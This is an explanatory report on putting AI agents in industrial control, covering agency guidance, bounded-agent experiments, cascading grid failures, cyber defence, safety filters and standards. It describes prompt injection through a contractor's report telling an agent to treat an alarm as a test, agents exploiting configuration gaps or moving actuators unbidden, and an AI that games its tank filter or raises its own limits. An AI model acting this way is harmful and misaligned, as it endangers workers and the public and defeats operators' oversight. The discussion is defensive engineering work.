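The most authoritative objection to giving these agents more control came in December 2025 from government agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here for the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote it, advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The guidance is voluntary and sets out four principles:

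1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how developers build it securely and what staff need to know.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, or whether an established method would do.
3. Establish governance and testing, with clear responsibilities and trials away from live equipment.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that the plant can return to conventional automation or manual control.

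The main reason for the warning about safety decisions is reliability. A language model can hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false answer. If it wrongly tells an operator that a second gauge reads normal, the operator might keep a failing compressor running. It is also hard to establish why a model reached a decision, which complicates repairs and audits. Accuracy can drift as the plant changes, false alarms distract operators, and staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. AI connections can also give attackers a new way in.

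CISA places language models mainly in business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant. It recommends exporting this data rather than giving the AI lasting access to the operational technology network. It also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. NSA's (2025) summary of the guidance adds that owners should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

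An agent could still diagnose the hot compressor or propose a lower speed. The strongest warning applies to safety decisions, such as whether to override the shutdown at 150 °C. Decisions between these two kinds are harder to judge, because a set-point change made to save production can also move a process closer to a dangerous limit.

### Bounded tools and simulated checks

Researchers who favour agents in the control room usually accept that the model will make mistakes, and try to stop them before they reach the equipment. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a planner and requires each of its proposals to pass an external check based on rules or a simulation.

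In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested a strict version on a simulated chemical plant that is unstable without control. The agent could adjust nine set points within limits, switch on two existing control features, or start one of four approved procedures, such as halving production. It could also do nothing or order a controlled shutdown, but it couldn't move a valve. It had to wait at least 15 minutes between decisions and could make no more than 12 in 48 hours. Eslami and Yu's analysis supports limits of this kind.

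Software checked each proposal against fixed limits. For changes to set points and control features, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the change. It rejected any change that would cause a shutdown, bring one forward or leave too little margin below the pressure and temperature limits. The agent then had one chance to revise its proposal.

The models stabilised the plant in almost every disturbance that shut it down under its basic controls, and they identified causes that a table of rules had missed. But the plant also survived the dangerous disturbances in the main test when it used its full set of conventional controls. Plants often run with some of those controls switched off, and the models could switch them on, so some of their success may have come from restoring ordinary automation.

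The agents also intervened in disturbances that would have corrected themselves, and sometimes abandoned a diagnosis. In other cases, a series of changes destabilised the liquid level in one vessel. Checking each action separately can miss that kind of failure.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared several kinds of check on a simulated acetone plant. They ran 20 fault scenarios, including failed pumps and lost cooling, with four fairly small language models.

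| Arrangement | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, with a check | 5 to 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no check | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, checked against fixed rules | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, checked by a language model | 15 |

The first three models recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the $399,000 that the plant lost without an agent. In four scenarios, no single action evaluated could have prevented a stop, so five stops may be close to the best possible result. Fixed rules helped the weakest model a great deal, while a second language model made its results slightly worse. This favours checks that don't share the agent's weaknesses.

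The comparison favors the agents because nobody intervened in the plant that had no agent. A competent operator would start a standby pump when the main one failed. The experiment therefore shows that agents can be better than no response, but not that they can match a control-room crew.

Both experiments also gave the simulated checks an advantage they wouldn't have in a real plant. In OperAItor, the checking model matched the plant exactly. Alhazmi's simulator started from the plant's true state and was given the disturbance under way. In the gas plant, too small a speed cut could pass a simulated check if the simulation left out the scale in the cooler.

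Rehearsal in a simulator also creates the risk that an agent will treat a live plant as another exercise and try changes that would be harmless only in a simulation.

Models are also improving quickly. The agencies wrote their guidance a year ago, and the small models in OperAItor are much weaker than the best available. Better models should make fewer mistakes in diagnosis and need less help with vague questions, so advice based on 2025 error rates may become too cautious for work orders and routine set points.

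Safety decisions are harder to justify in this way because they require very low failure rates in rare situations. An agent that chose correctly in 99 of 100 emergencies would still fail ten times as often as a shutdown system that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Both experiments left the automatic shutdown systems in place, outside the agent's control.

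## Failures that spread, and cyber attack

The simulated chemical plants in those experiments had one agent each, and nobody was trying to deceive it. A working plant has many controllers, often from different suppliers, and shares a power grid or a pipeline with other plants that have controllers of their own. Even if each controller responds sensibly to its own measurements, together they can make a disturbance worse. The connections between them also give an attacker more ways to break in.

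### Controllers that correct the same error

Suppose several compressors in a gas plant feed one pipe, and each has its own AI controller that adjusts the compressor's speed to keep the pipe's pressure steady. The pressure is 10 kPa too high. Two controllers detect this, and each slows its compressor enough to remove the full 10 kPa. The pressure falls by 20 kPa and is now 10 kPa too low, so both controllers overcorrect by the same amount in the other direction. The pressure keeps swinging indefinitely, although either controller alone would have fixed the error in one step.

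If n controllers each correct a fraction k of the same error at every step, the result is:

new error = (1 − n·k) × old error

When n controllers each correct a fraction k of the same error at every step, the error dies out only if k is positive and below 2/n. When k is 0.3, a controller tested alone removes 30% of the error at each step, which looks cautious. But once the plant has seven or more of them, 0.3 is above the limit and the error no longer dies out.

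| Controllers with k = 0.3 | Error multiplies by | A 10 kPa error after four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.4 kPa |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.001 kPa |
| 6 | −0.8 | 4.1 kPa |
| 7 | −1.1 | 14.6 kPa and growing |

The plant could run six of these controllers safely, but adding a seventh would make the pressure unstable. Testing the seventh on its own wouldn't reveal the problem. If the controllers act on readings that are one step old, the limit on k drops from 2/n to 1/n, and four controllers are enough to make the pressure unstable.

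Real controllers differ and don't all act at the same moment, so the swings would be less regular. The usual remedies are to make one controller responsible for the pressure or to give each a share of the correction. Generators on a power grid share the correction through the droop rule, which makes each one respond in proportion to its size. Retraining a learned controller can change k without anyone choosing the new value, so engineers need to test the group again after an update.

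### One mistake at many sites

Controllers that run the same model can also fail together without affecting one another. Suppose the AI at each of ten gas plants wrongly stops production on one day in 100. If the mistakes are independent, all ten plants stop on the same day about once in 10²⁰ days. If the plants share a model and the same conditions trigger its mistake everywhere, they all stop once in 100 days.

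Whether ten plants fail at different times or all at once, each loses the same amount of production, so its owner would see no difference in its own records. Customers would notice, because a gas network can cover the loss of one plant far more easily than the loss of ten. Power grids have the same problem, because the N-1 rule only requires them to withstand the loss of any one element, and a shared mistake can remove many at once.

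A shared trigger could be an unusual heatwave, a faulty weather forecast or a software update, such as the firmware update that made Microsoft's Narya flag too many servers. Narya limits the damage from such an error by capping how many servers it can block at once, and a gas network could cap plant shutdowns in the same way. Suppliers can also send an update to one site and wait before sending it to the rest. Buying from several suppliers helps less than it might seem, because models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes.

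### How the Iberian blackout spread

On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the official investigation, which attributes the collapse to a combination of oscillations, poor voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections. AI did not cause the blackout, but the blackout is relevant to AI because many of the responses that spread it were automatic and made sense for the individual equipment involved.

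The main problem was high voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, and lightly loaded lines add to that surplus. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage.

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid oscillated twice. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own report, traces the first oscillation to a probable control fault at a solar plant. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. They had also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dropped during the oscillations.

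ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several regions |
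| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The system collapses |

Under Spanish rules at the time, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. A solar farm that absorbed 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) at 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW. So when plants cut output, they pushed up a voltage that was already rising.

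Plants then disconnected to protect themselves from the high voltage, and stopped absorbing reactive power altogether. The generation lost near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars. The voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected. A simple formula shows how quickly this can get out of hand. If each megawatt lost causes r more megawatts to disconnect, then:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − r)

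When r is 0.5, an initial loss of 100 MW grows to 200 MW and stops. When r is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, because the losses continue until something else stops them or nothing is left to disconnect. In Spain, each of the three groups of disconnections in the table was larger than the one before.

Some plants disconnected too early. The panel found protection thresholds set below the required limits, and some devices tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. According to Red Eléctrica, the voltage on the 400 kV side near Granada was below 418 kV before the trip, under Spain's limit of 435 kV. Data from two manufacturers showed rooftop solar systems tripping as the grid voltage rose. Thousands of small devices with similar settings can fail together, much as identical AI models can.

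The grid's emergency defences could not stop the collapse. Automatic load shedding disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which helps if the only problem is too little generation. According to Red Eléctrica, disconnecting customers also raised the voltage, because the grid was carrying less power. A direct-current link kept sending 1,000 MW to France, as its settings required, while Spain ran short of power. Power Magazine reports that the load-shedding schemes worked as designed, but their designers had planned mainly for low frequency rather than high voltage.

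Manual control was also too slow. At 12:32, operators had about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity in service and could not connect the rest in time. They had asked a gas-fired power station to start, but it needed an hour and a half. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US electricity research institute EPRI, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning.

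Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and Red Eléctrica has reasons to emphasise the generators' failures. The expert panel, which doesn't assign liability, found problems with both Red Eléctrica and the generators. It recommends automatic switching of reactors, generators that respond to the voltage itself, and smoother changes in output. So the panel supports more conventional automation, which doesn't need AI.

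Red Eléctrica's comments on electricity prices are more relevant to AI. Solar plants can change their output within seconds when the market price moves, which benefits each plant but can unbalance the grid. Faster trading software could make these changes more abrupt, especially if many plants used the same product. A controller trained only to maximize its own plant's revenue won't learn to avoid this, because its reward doesn't depend on the grid's voltage.

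Failures can spread through overloaded lines too. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, an overloaded line disconnected, and the two remaining connections to the affected area then tripped. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that generation and demand in the isolated area were so far out of balance that load shedding couldn't keep it running.

### False data and misleading text

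None of the failures so far involved an attacker. Someone who can alter the data an AI acts on may be able to influence its decisions without tampering with the AI. In the gas plant, false readings could slow a healthy compressor or keep a failing one at full speed. A faulty sensor could do the same, but an attacker can choose the timing and direction of the error.

Software can compare readings that ought to agree. A compressor's outlet temperature depends on its inlet temperature and on how much it raises the pressure, so a sudden jump in one sensor without any change in the others is suspicious. This check also helps against faults. It fails if the attacker can alter all the related readings consistently, so at least one of them should come from equipment on a separate network.

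A language-model agent can also be misled by text, a problem known as prompt injection. The model receives its instructions, the equipment manual and the maintenance log as text, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions. A contractor's report might contain an instruction to treat a high-temperature alarm as a test. An engineer would probably question it, but an agent might follow it. A filter for suspicious text can catch some cases, but it is safer to assume that a few will get through and to restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

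### From an intrusion to a moving valve

Those restrictions matter because write access lets an attacker cause physical effects directly. An attacker who takes over a predictive system can steal its data or issue false warnings, but a person still has to act on the warnings. If the AI can write the compressor's speed set point, the attacker can change the speed. If it can also rewrite the controller's program, the attacker may be able to remove the limits on that speed.

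Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the US consultancy Booz Allen found in an isolated laboratory that AI agents could operate unfamiliar industrial systems. Attackers therefore need less specialist knowledge of a plant, although a laboratory result doesn't show how often they would succeed against a well-defended one.

Many sites are not well defended. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. Agencies need a list of their networked operational technology and similar devices to protect them, but only 7 of 22 civilian agencies had fully met the requirement to make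 one, according to a government review cited in the article.

AI is already making attacks faster. On 30 November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, about attackers who use language-model agents to automate parts of an intrusion. It reports numerous incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The agents use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as human attackers, but they can reach more targets and try more routes. The alert doesn't report that any of these attacks moved industrial equipment.

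### Keeping an intrusion away from the equipment

Because the weaknesses are familiar, most of the defences are too. In its alert, CISA recommends removing systems from the internet where possible, applying security updates promptly, separating networks and giving each account only the permissions it needs. In the gas plant, these and a few other measures would work as follows.

| Defence | In the gas plant | What it leaves open |
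|---|---|---|
| Separated networks | Office computers can't reach the compressor controls directly | Approved connections between the networks |
| Read-only link | Readings go out to the AI, but no commands can come back | An operator may follow bad advice |
| Least privilege | The AI can write one speed set point and nothing else | Harmful values of that set point |
| Authenticated commands | The controller rejects commands without proof of who sent them | Bad commands from a genuine sender |
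| Incident plan | Named staff know when and how to disconnect the AI | Damage before they act |

A read-only link is the strongest of these for predictive and advisory systems. Some of these links use hardware that carries data in only one direction, so an intruder can't reverse the flow by changing a setting. The joint guidance of December 2025 favours exporting data over giving AI lasting access to the plant. A closed-loop controller can't use a read-only link, because it has to send commands back. Its owner can still limit those commands to a few values, such as a single speed setting between 70% and 100%.

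To authenticate a command, the sender attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. A counter in each message lets the controller reject an old command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. These checks don't stop a harmful command that the AI issues in response to false data, because that command carries a valid code.

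An attacker who takes over a cloud service that controls many plants could reach all of them. Separate keys and permissions for each site make that harder. The incident plan should also cover how each plant will run, by hand if necessary, once staff have disconnected the AI.

### Agents that act outside their instructions

An agent can misuse its access even when nobody has attacked it. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such cases in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is their term for advanced AI. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or undermine human oversight. Their examples include moving physical actuators without authorisation. The definition excludes an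 agent that follows an attacker's hidden text, because the attacker instructed it.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, though they add that the practices may apply to companies that deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test AI models. Much of it carries over to a plant. It recommends:

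- access only to the data, systems and tools an agent needs for its task
- a short list of permitted network connections, all through a monitored gateway
- security controls that assume agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes
- a fast way to block or stop an agent, with regular drills
- a check that containment works before the agent starts again

The third recommendation changes which setups count as safe. A plant might leave an unused connection to its control network open because no employee knows about it, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task might find it.

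Stopping an agent quickly is also more complicated in a plant than in a test environment. If the agent has slowed one compressor and is about to start another, stopping it between the two steps could leave the pipeline short of gas. The plant's ordinary control software must be able to finish or reverse the sequence, so engineers should test a stop at each step.

Agencies in several countries had given broader advice in May 2026. Canada's version, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), notes that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*). This is another reason for a plant to start with set points that staff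 can quickly restore.

### AI as a defence

AI can also help defenders. It can examine every command on a control network, which no team of people could do. It can search for old weaknesses, draft repairs and help rebuild systems after an attack. A speaker quoted in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* argues that if attackers use agents, defenders will have to respond at the same speed with the same tools. CISA's alert supports part of this argument, since it recommends watching for the sudden bursts of activity that automated attacks produce.

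The harder decision is whether the defending software should act on what it finds. A detector that checks 10,000 commands a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000 raises ten false alarms a day. That is 3,650 a year, in which the plant might face only one real attack. If every alarm stopped a compressor at a cost of $40,000, the false alarms would cost $146 million a year. If an alarm only closed a remote connection until someone checked it, the detector might be well worth having.

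CISA recommends that organisations choose in advance who will carry out pre-approved, tested containment actions. A plant could let software take the least disruptive of these actions, such as closing a remote session or returning the AI to read-only access, but leave an operator to decide whether to stop equipment. Repairs would still take time, because although an AI may write a fix in minutes, engineers have to test it before installing it.

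## Safety limits that do not depend on the AI

Engineers mainly protect a plant from harmful commands by its own AI by letting the AI optimise only within limits that a simpler system enforces. A safety filter can correct each command before it reaches the equipment. If the process still gets too close to a limit, a simple backup controller can take over from the AI, and a safety instrumented system can shut the equipment down.

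### Filtering each command

The simplest filter is a fixed range, such as a compressor speed between 70% and 100%. A fixed range isn't enough when the danger also depends on the state of the process. For example, filling a tank at 0.3 metres a minute is harmless when the tank is half empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, makes the same point about processes that respond slowly to their controllers.

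A barrier condition ties the limit to the distance that remains. Let h be that distance, which is positive while the process is safe and zero at the limit:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the process may use up the remaining distance. The filter then picks the allowed command nearest to the AI's:

minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to the barrier condition

Here u_AI is the command the AI asked for, and u is the one the filter sends on.

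Suppose a tank is 10 metres high and the filter lets its level rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining space. At 9 metres, the AI commands a rise of 0.3 metres a minute, and the filter reduces it to 0.1. A command of 0.05 would have passed unchanged. A minute later 0.9 metres remain, so the limit falls to 0.09. If the AI keeps commanding 0.3, the level reaches 9.65 metres after ten minutes and 9.96 after half an hour, but never 10.

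That guarantee depends on the gauge being accurate. If the gauge reads one metre low, it shows 9 metres when the tank is already full. The filter calculates correctly from that reading, allows the level to rise another 0.1 metres a minute, and the tank overflows. Designers can allow for small errors by lowering the limit, for example to 9.8 metres for a gauge that may be wrong by 0.2 metres, but no practical margin is enough for a gauge that has stuck.

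A filter can also run out of allowed commands. Suppose the pipeline feeding the tank can't safely run at less than 0.2 metres a minute. At 9 metres, one rule requires at least 0.2 and the other allows at most 0.1. The rules begin to conflict at 8 metres, so the plant has to divert the flow to another tank before then. Some filters avoid this by simulating ahead and accepting a command only if a safe sequence of commands would still be available afterwards.

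### Experiments on robots

Researchers have tested filters on robots, where a mistake usually does less harm than it would in a refinery. *CBF-RL* (2025) applies a barrier condition while a reinforcement-learning controller is training. The trained controller then ran without a filter on a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. The result suggests that a controller can learn to respect limits, but leaving out the filter removes the independent check.

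*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter itself, for machines with so many moving parts that a barrier formula is hard to write. On hardware, the system sets target positions for the joints, and basic feedback loops move the joints there. A standard learning controller trained with the finished filter had safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two test environments. A controller without a filter had a safety rate of 21.5%, but in a different test, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure the filter's benefit. Engineers can't inspect a learned filter as easily as a barrier formula.

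Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi so that AI can control industrial robots. Most factory robots run fixed programs and can't adjust to variations in material. An architecture like this makes it possible to supervise such adjustments, but operating records are needed to show how often the safeguards fail.

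### Switching to a simple controller

A filter corrects the AI's commands but leaves it in control. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a monitor switches between the AI, which serves as the high-performance controller, and a simple controller that engineers have already proven. Google's cooling system worked in a similar way, with fixed rules as the backup.

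The simple controller may waste energy or produce less, since it only has to keep the process safe. The harder problem is when to switch. TR 5469 points out that inertia can carry a process into danger even after the backup has taken over. One way to set the boundary is:

switching point = limit − fastest rise × (time to detect + time to recover) − sensor error

The gas plant's compressor trips at 150 °C. Suppose its temperature can rise by 2 °C a minute, the monitor checks once a minute, and the backup needs two minutes to stop the rise. With a sensor error of up to 2 °C, the switching point is 150 − 2 × (1 + 2) − 2 = 142 °C. If scale in the cooler means that the backup needs four minutes, the switching point drops to 138 °C. The compressor is already running at 135 °C, so its temperature can rise by only 3 °C before the backup takes over from the AI.

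Engineers should calculate the fastest rise from the worst command the equipment would accept. If they used the AI's records instead, and its commands have been mild so far, the figure would be too low and the backup would take over too late.

Returning control to the AI also needs a rule. If the AI regained control as soon as the temperature fell below 142 °C, control might keep switching back and forth between the two controllers and destabilise the process. Eslami and Yu analyse a remedy called hysteresis, which sets a different threshold for switching in each direction. If the AI regains control only at 136 °C, the temperature has to climb six degrees before the next switch. At 2 °C a minute, that takes at least three minutes.

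The monitor can also switch when conditions no longer resemble the AI's training data. Checking each sensor against its own range may miss this, because a high load and a cold inlet could each appear in the training data but never together. The AI's own confidence is a poor trigger, since neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. TR 5469 allows the monitor to use AI, but then designers have to justify how independent it is of the AI it checks.

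Simplex also requires a safe state that the backup can reach in time. A compressor can usually slow down or stop, but a ship in a busy strait may have no such state.

### The independent trip

A safety instrumented system shuts equipment down at a set limit, even if that stops production. For the compressor, it would have its own temperature sensor, small controller and means of cutting the power at 150 °C, a shutdown that engineers call a trip. The AI has no write access to any part of this system.

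Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains how engineers specify such systems in *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026). The general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a trip that has to act less than once a year, the levels correspond to these chances of failure:

| Level | Chance that the trip fails when needed |
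|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one function, such as stopping the compressor at 150 °C, rather than to the whole safety system. Higher levels have stricter rules for hardware, software and working procedures. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

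The failure probability alone doesn't give the accident rate, which also depends on how often the process needs the trip:

accidents per year = demands per year × chance that the trip fails

Other layers of protection keep that demand rate low. In the gas plant, operators respond to an alarm before the temperature reaches 150 °C. Suppose the cooling fails once a year and operators correct the problem nine times out of ten. Suppose an AI then runs the compressor closer to its limit to increase output, and the alarm comes too late for anyone to respond.

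| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Share that operators fail to correct | 1 in 10 | All |
| Demands on the trip a year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the trip fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Accidents | One in 1,000 years | One in 100 years |

The AI hasn't changed the trip's hardware, but accidents are now ten times as likely. At one demand a year, the trip also moves into IEC 61508's high-demand mode, where the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand. The plant therefore has to repeat its safety analysis.

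More frequent testing could offset the extra demand. Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year. A fault lasts six months on average before anyone finds it, so the trip is out of action about 1% of the time. Staff would have to test it about every five weeks to restore the old accident rate. Lundteigen notes that frequent testing compensates for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable.

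An AI could also reduce demands on the trip by holding the temperature steadier. The trip acted only once in ten years before the AI was installed, so the plant would need decades of trip records to see a difference. It could find out sooner by counting how often the temperature exceeds 145 °C under each controller.

### How two protections failed at Buncefield

Multiplying each protective layer's chance of failure gives the chance that all of them fail only if the layers fail independently. *Buncefield*, a report by the regulators responsible for major industrial hazards in England and Wales (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes how a gauge and its backup failed together at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005. The depot's equipment was conventional, but an AI that controlled filling would have depended on the same protections.

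Tank 912 had been filling with petrol since the previous evening. At 03:05 the level reading stopped rising when the tank was about two-thirds full, according to ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents. The gauge's three alarms used the same reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have closed the incoming pipelines, but it didn't work either. By 05:37 the tank was overflowing, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after 06:00. The accident injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

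The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position. The installers thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in a position that disabled the switch after a routine test, whatever the switch's rated integrity level. The UK safety regulator HSE told other sites, in its *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, to padlock the lever in its working position after every test.

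The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. The contractor that maintained the gauge had also installed the switch, and the depot's managers kept no proper record of faults in either. As the gauge became less reliable, staff depended more on the switch, although it was often out of action. The devices were physically separate but shared weak maintenance and supervision.

Software could have detected the frozen reading by comparing it with the flow of petrol into the tank. The COMAH Competent Authority reports that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the two did not match. A paper by JRC, the European Commission's research centre, suggests that the installed version already had a similar function, but that nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912.

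A safety filter using the same gauge would not have helped. If the gauge in the 10-metre tank stuck at 6.7 metres, the filter would keep allowing the tank to fill at 0.33 metres a minute until someone noticed the overflow. The final trip needs its own sensor, and staff have to check that it works both during and after each test.

Supervisors at Buncefield also used the alarms to control filling, and sometimes deliberately filled past them. An AI rewarded for using as much of each tank as possible could similarly come to treat the trip as its normal stopping point. Penalizing the AI each time it approached the trip would discourage this, and operators could withdraw its control if it did so often.

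### What the standards allow

IEC 61508 dates from 1998, and its second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Lundteigen reads that edition as not permitting AI in safety functions. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reads the standard more narrowly, as recommending against AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation either way at SIL 1. On either reading, a designer would struggle to justify a neural network as the compressor's trip, but could still let an AI choose the compressor's speed while a conventional trip protects the machine.

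Engineers raised similar objections in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace relays in safety systems. They argued that software was harder to understand, could contain faults that went unnoticed for years and was too easy to change. Industry eventually agreed on methods for making such software safe, and it may do the same for AI. But a trained network is harder to check than ordinary code, because its specification is partly implicit in its training data.

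The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the standard's third edition. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The changes to that part include a clarification about AI. The second part adds requirements on common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several protections, as poor maintenance did at Buncefield.

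The most detailed guidance on AI is still TR 5469, which dates from January 2024 and describes methods without setting binding requirements. Its example scheme classifies AI in two ways. One is how well engineers can verify the technology:

- Class I: existing safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards need additional methods.
- Class III: no known methods reduce the risk enough.

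The other criterion is how the AI affects safety. Level A covers AI inside a safety function, and level B covers AI used only to develop the function. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI separated well enough from the function to have no effect on it.

An AI with no access to the trip can still belong at level C rather than level D. The report's example of level C is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the compressor's AI does. The scheme allows any class of AI at level D, including AI that keeps learning during operation. At level C, learning has to stop before the AI goes into service, and the scheme has no adequate method for Class III. Deep neural networks usually fall into Class II or III, so the compressor's AI could need much more justification than a plant owner who assumed level D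 would expect.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, lists three uses the specification will cover: AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Most plants would use the second arrangement. The successor was still in development in 2026. The listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the comment period on the committee draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April.

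### What tight limits cost

With the filter, the level in the 10-metre tank takes 22 minutes to rise from 9 metres to 9.9. At the rate the AI requested, it would take three minutes. If the filter allowed the level to rise each minute by up to three-tenths of the remaining space, it would take seven minutes, and the AI's first request would go through unchanged. But the tank would then depend more on a fast valve and an accurate gauge.

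If the limits are very tight, the AI has almost nothing left to decide. TR 5469 warns that the AI's behaviour may then mimic the limiter's, which removes the reason for installing the AI. The owner would still have to pay for its maintenance, security and testing.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that safety need not reduce performance. It proves that a learning controller can eventually perform as well as the best controller that is always safe, provided the filter is permissive enough to block only commands that would make a later failure unavoidable. The tank's filter is much stricter. It blocks filling at 0.3 metres a minute from 9 metres, which would be safe if the valve were certain to close in time. Real plants need some of that strictness because valves stick and gauges drift.

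The controller in *FAITH* earned less reward when its training didn't account for the filter, because it never adapted to having its commands changed. But a controller trained with the filter may learn to push against the limit and let the filter correct it. The plant would then depend on the filter routinely instead of only in rare emergencies. Engineers can detect this by logging how often the filter changes a command, and by how much.

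### Hazards nobody wrote down

A filter enforces only the limits in its program. The tank's filter prevents an overflow, but it would let the AI pump diesel into a petrol tank unless someone had written a rule against it. The filter can even create a hazard, because suddenly stopping the flow from a long pipeline can cause a pressure surge that damages the pipe.

Operators avoid many such hazards without written instructions, so the rules for avoiding them may be missing when an AI takes over. Engineers look for these hazards in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop where designers, operators and maintenance staff examine each part of a process and ask what would happen if, for instance, the flow were too high, stopped or reversed. For an AI, they also need to consider combinations of settings that no operator would choose, which a study based only on past operation would leave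 out.

The limits also need protection from later changes. At Buncefield, all control-room staff could alter the alarm settings. An AI with the same access could raise its own limit, so it should not be able to change the filter's settings. Any change should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for production.

Even a thorough study depends on what engineers know at the time. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the Buncefield explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have anticipated. A careful analysis before the accident might therefore have correctly identified the risk of an overflow and still set too low an integrity level for the switch.

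## Human supervision and taking back control

When engineers' written limits don't cover a hazard, the remaining protection is usually a person who notices the problem and takes over. Google, for example, said that operators could override its cooling AI at any time. The added safety depends on what the person has to do, how recently they last did it and how much warning they get.
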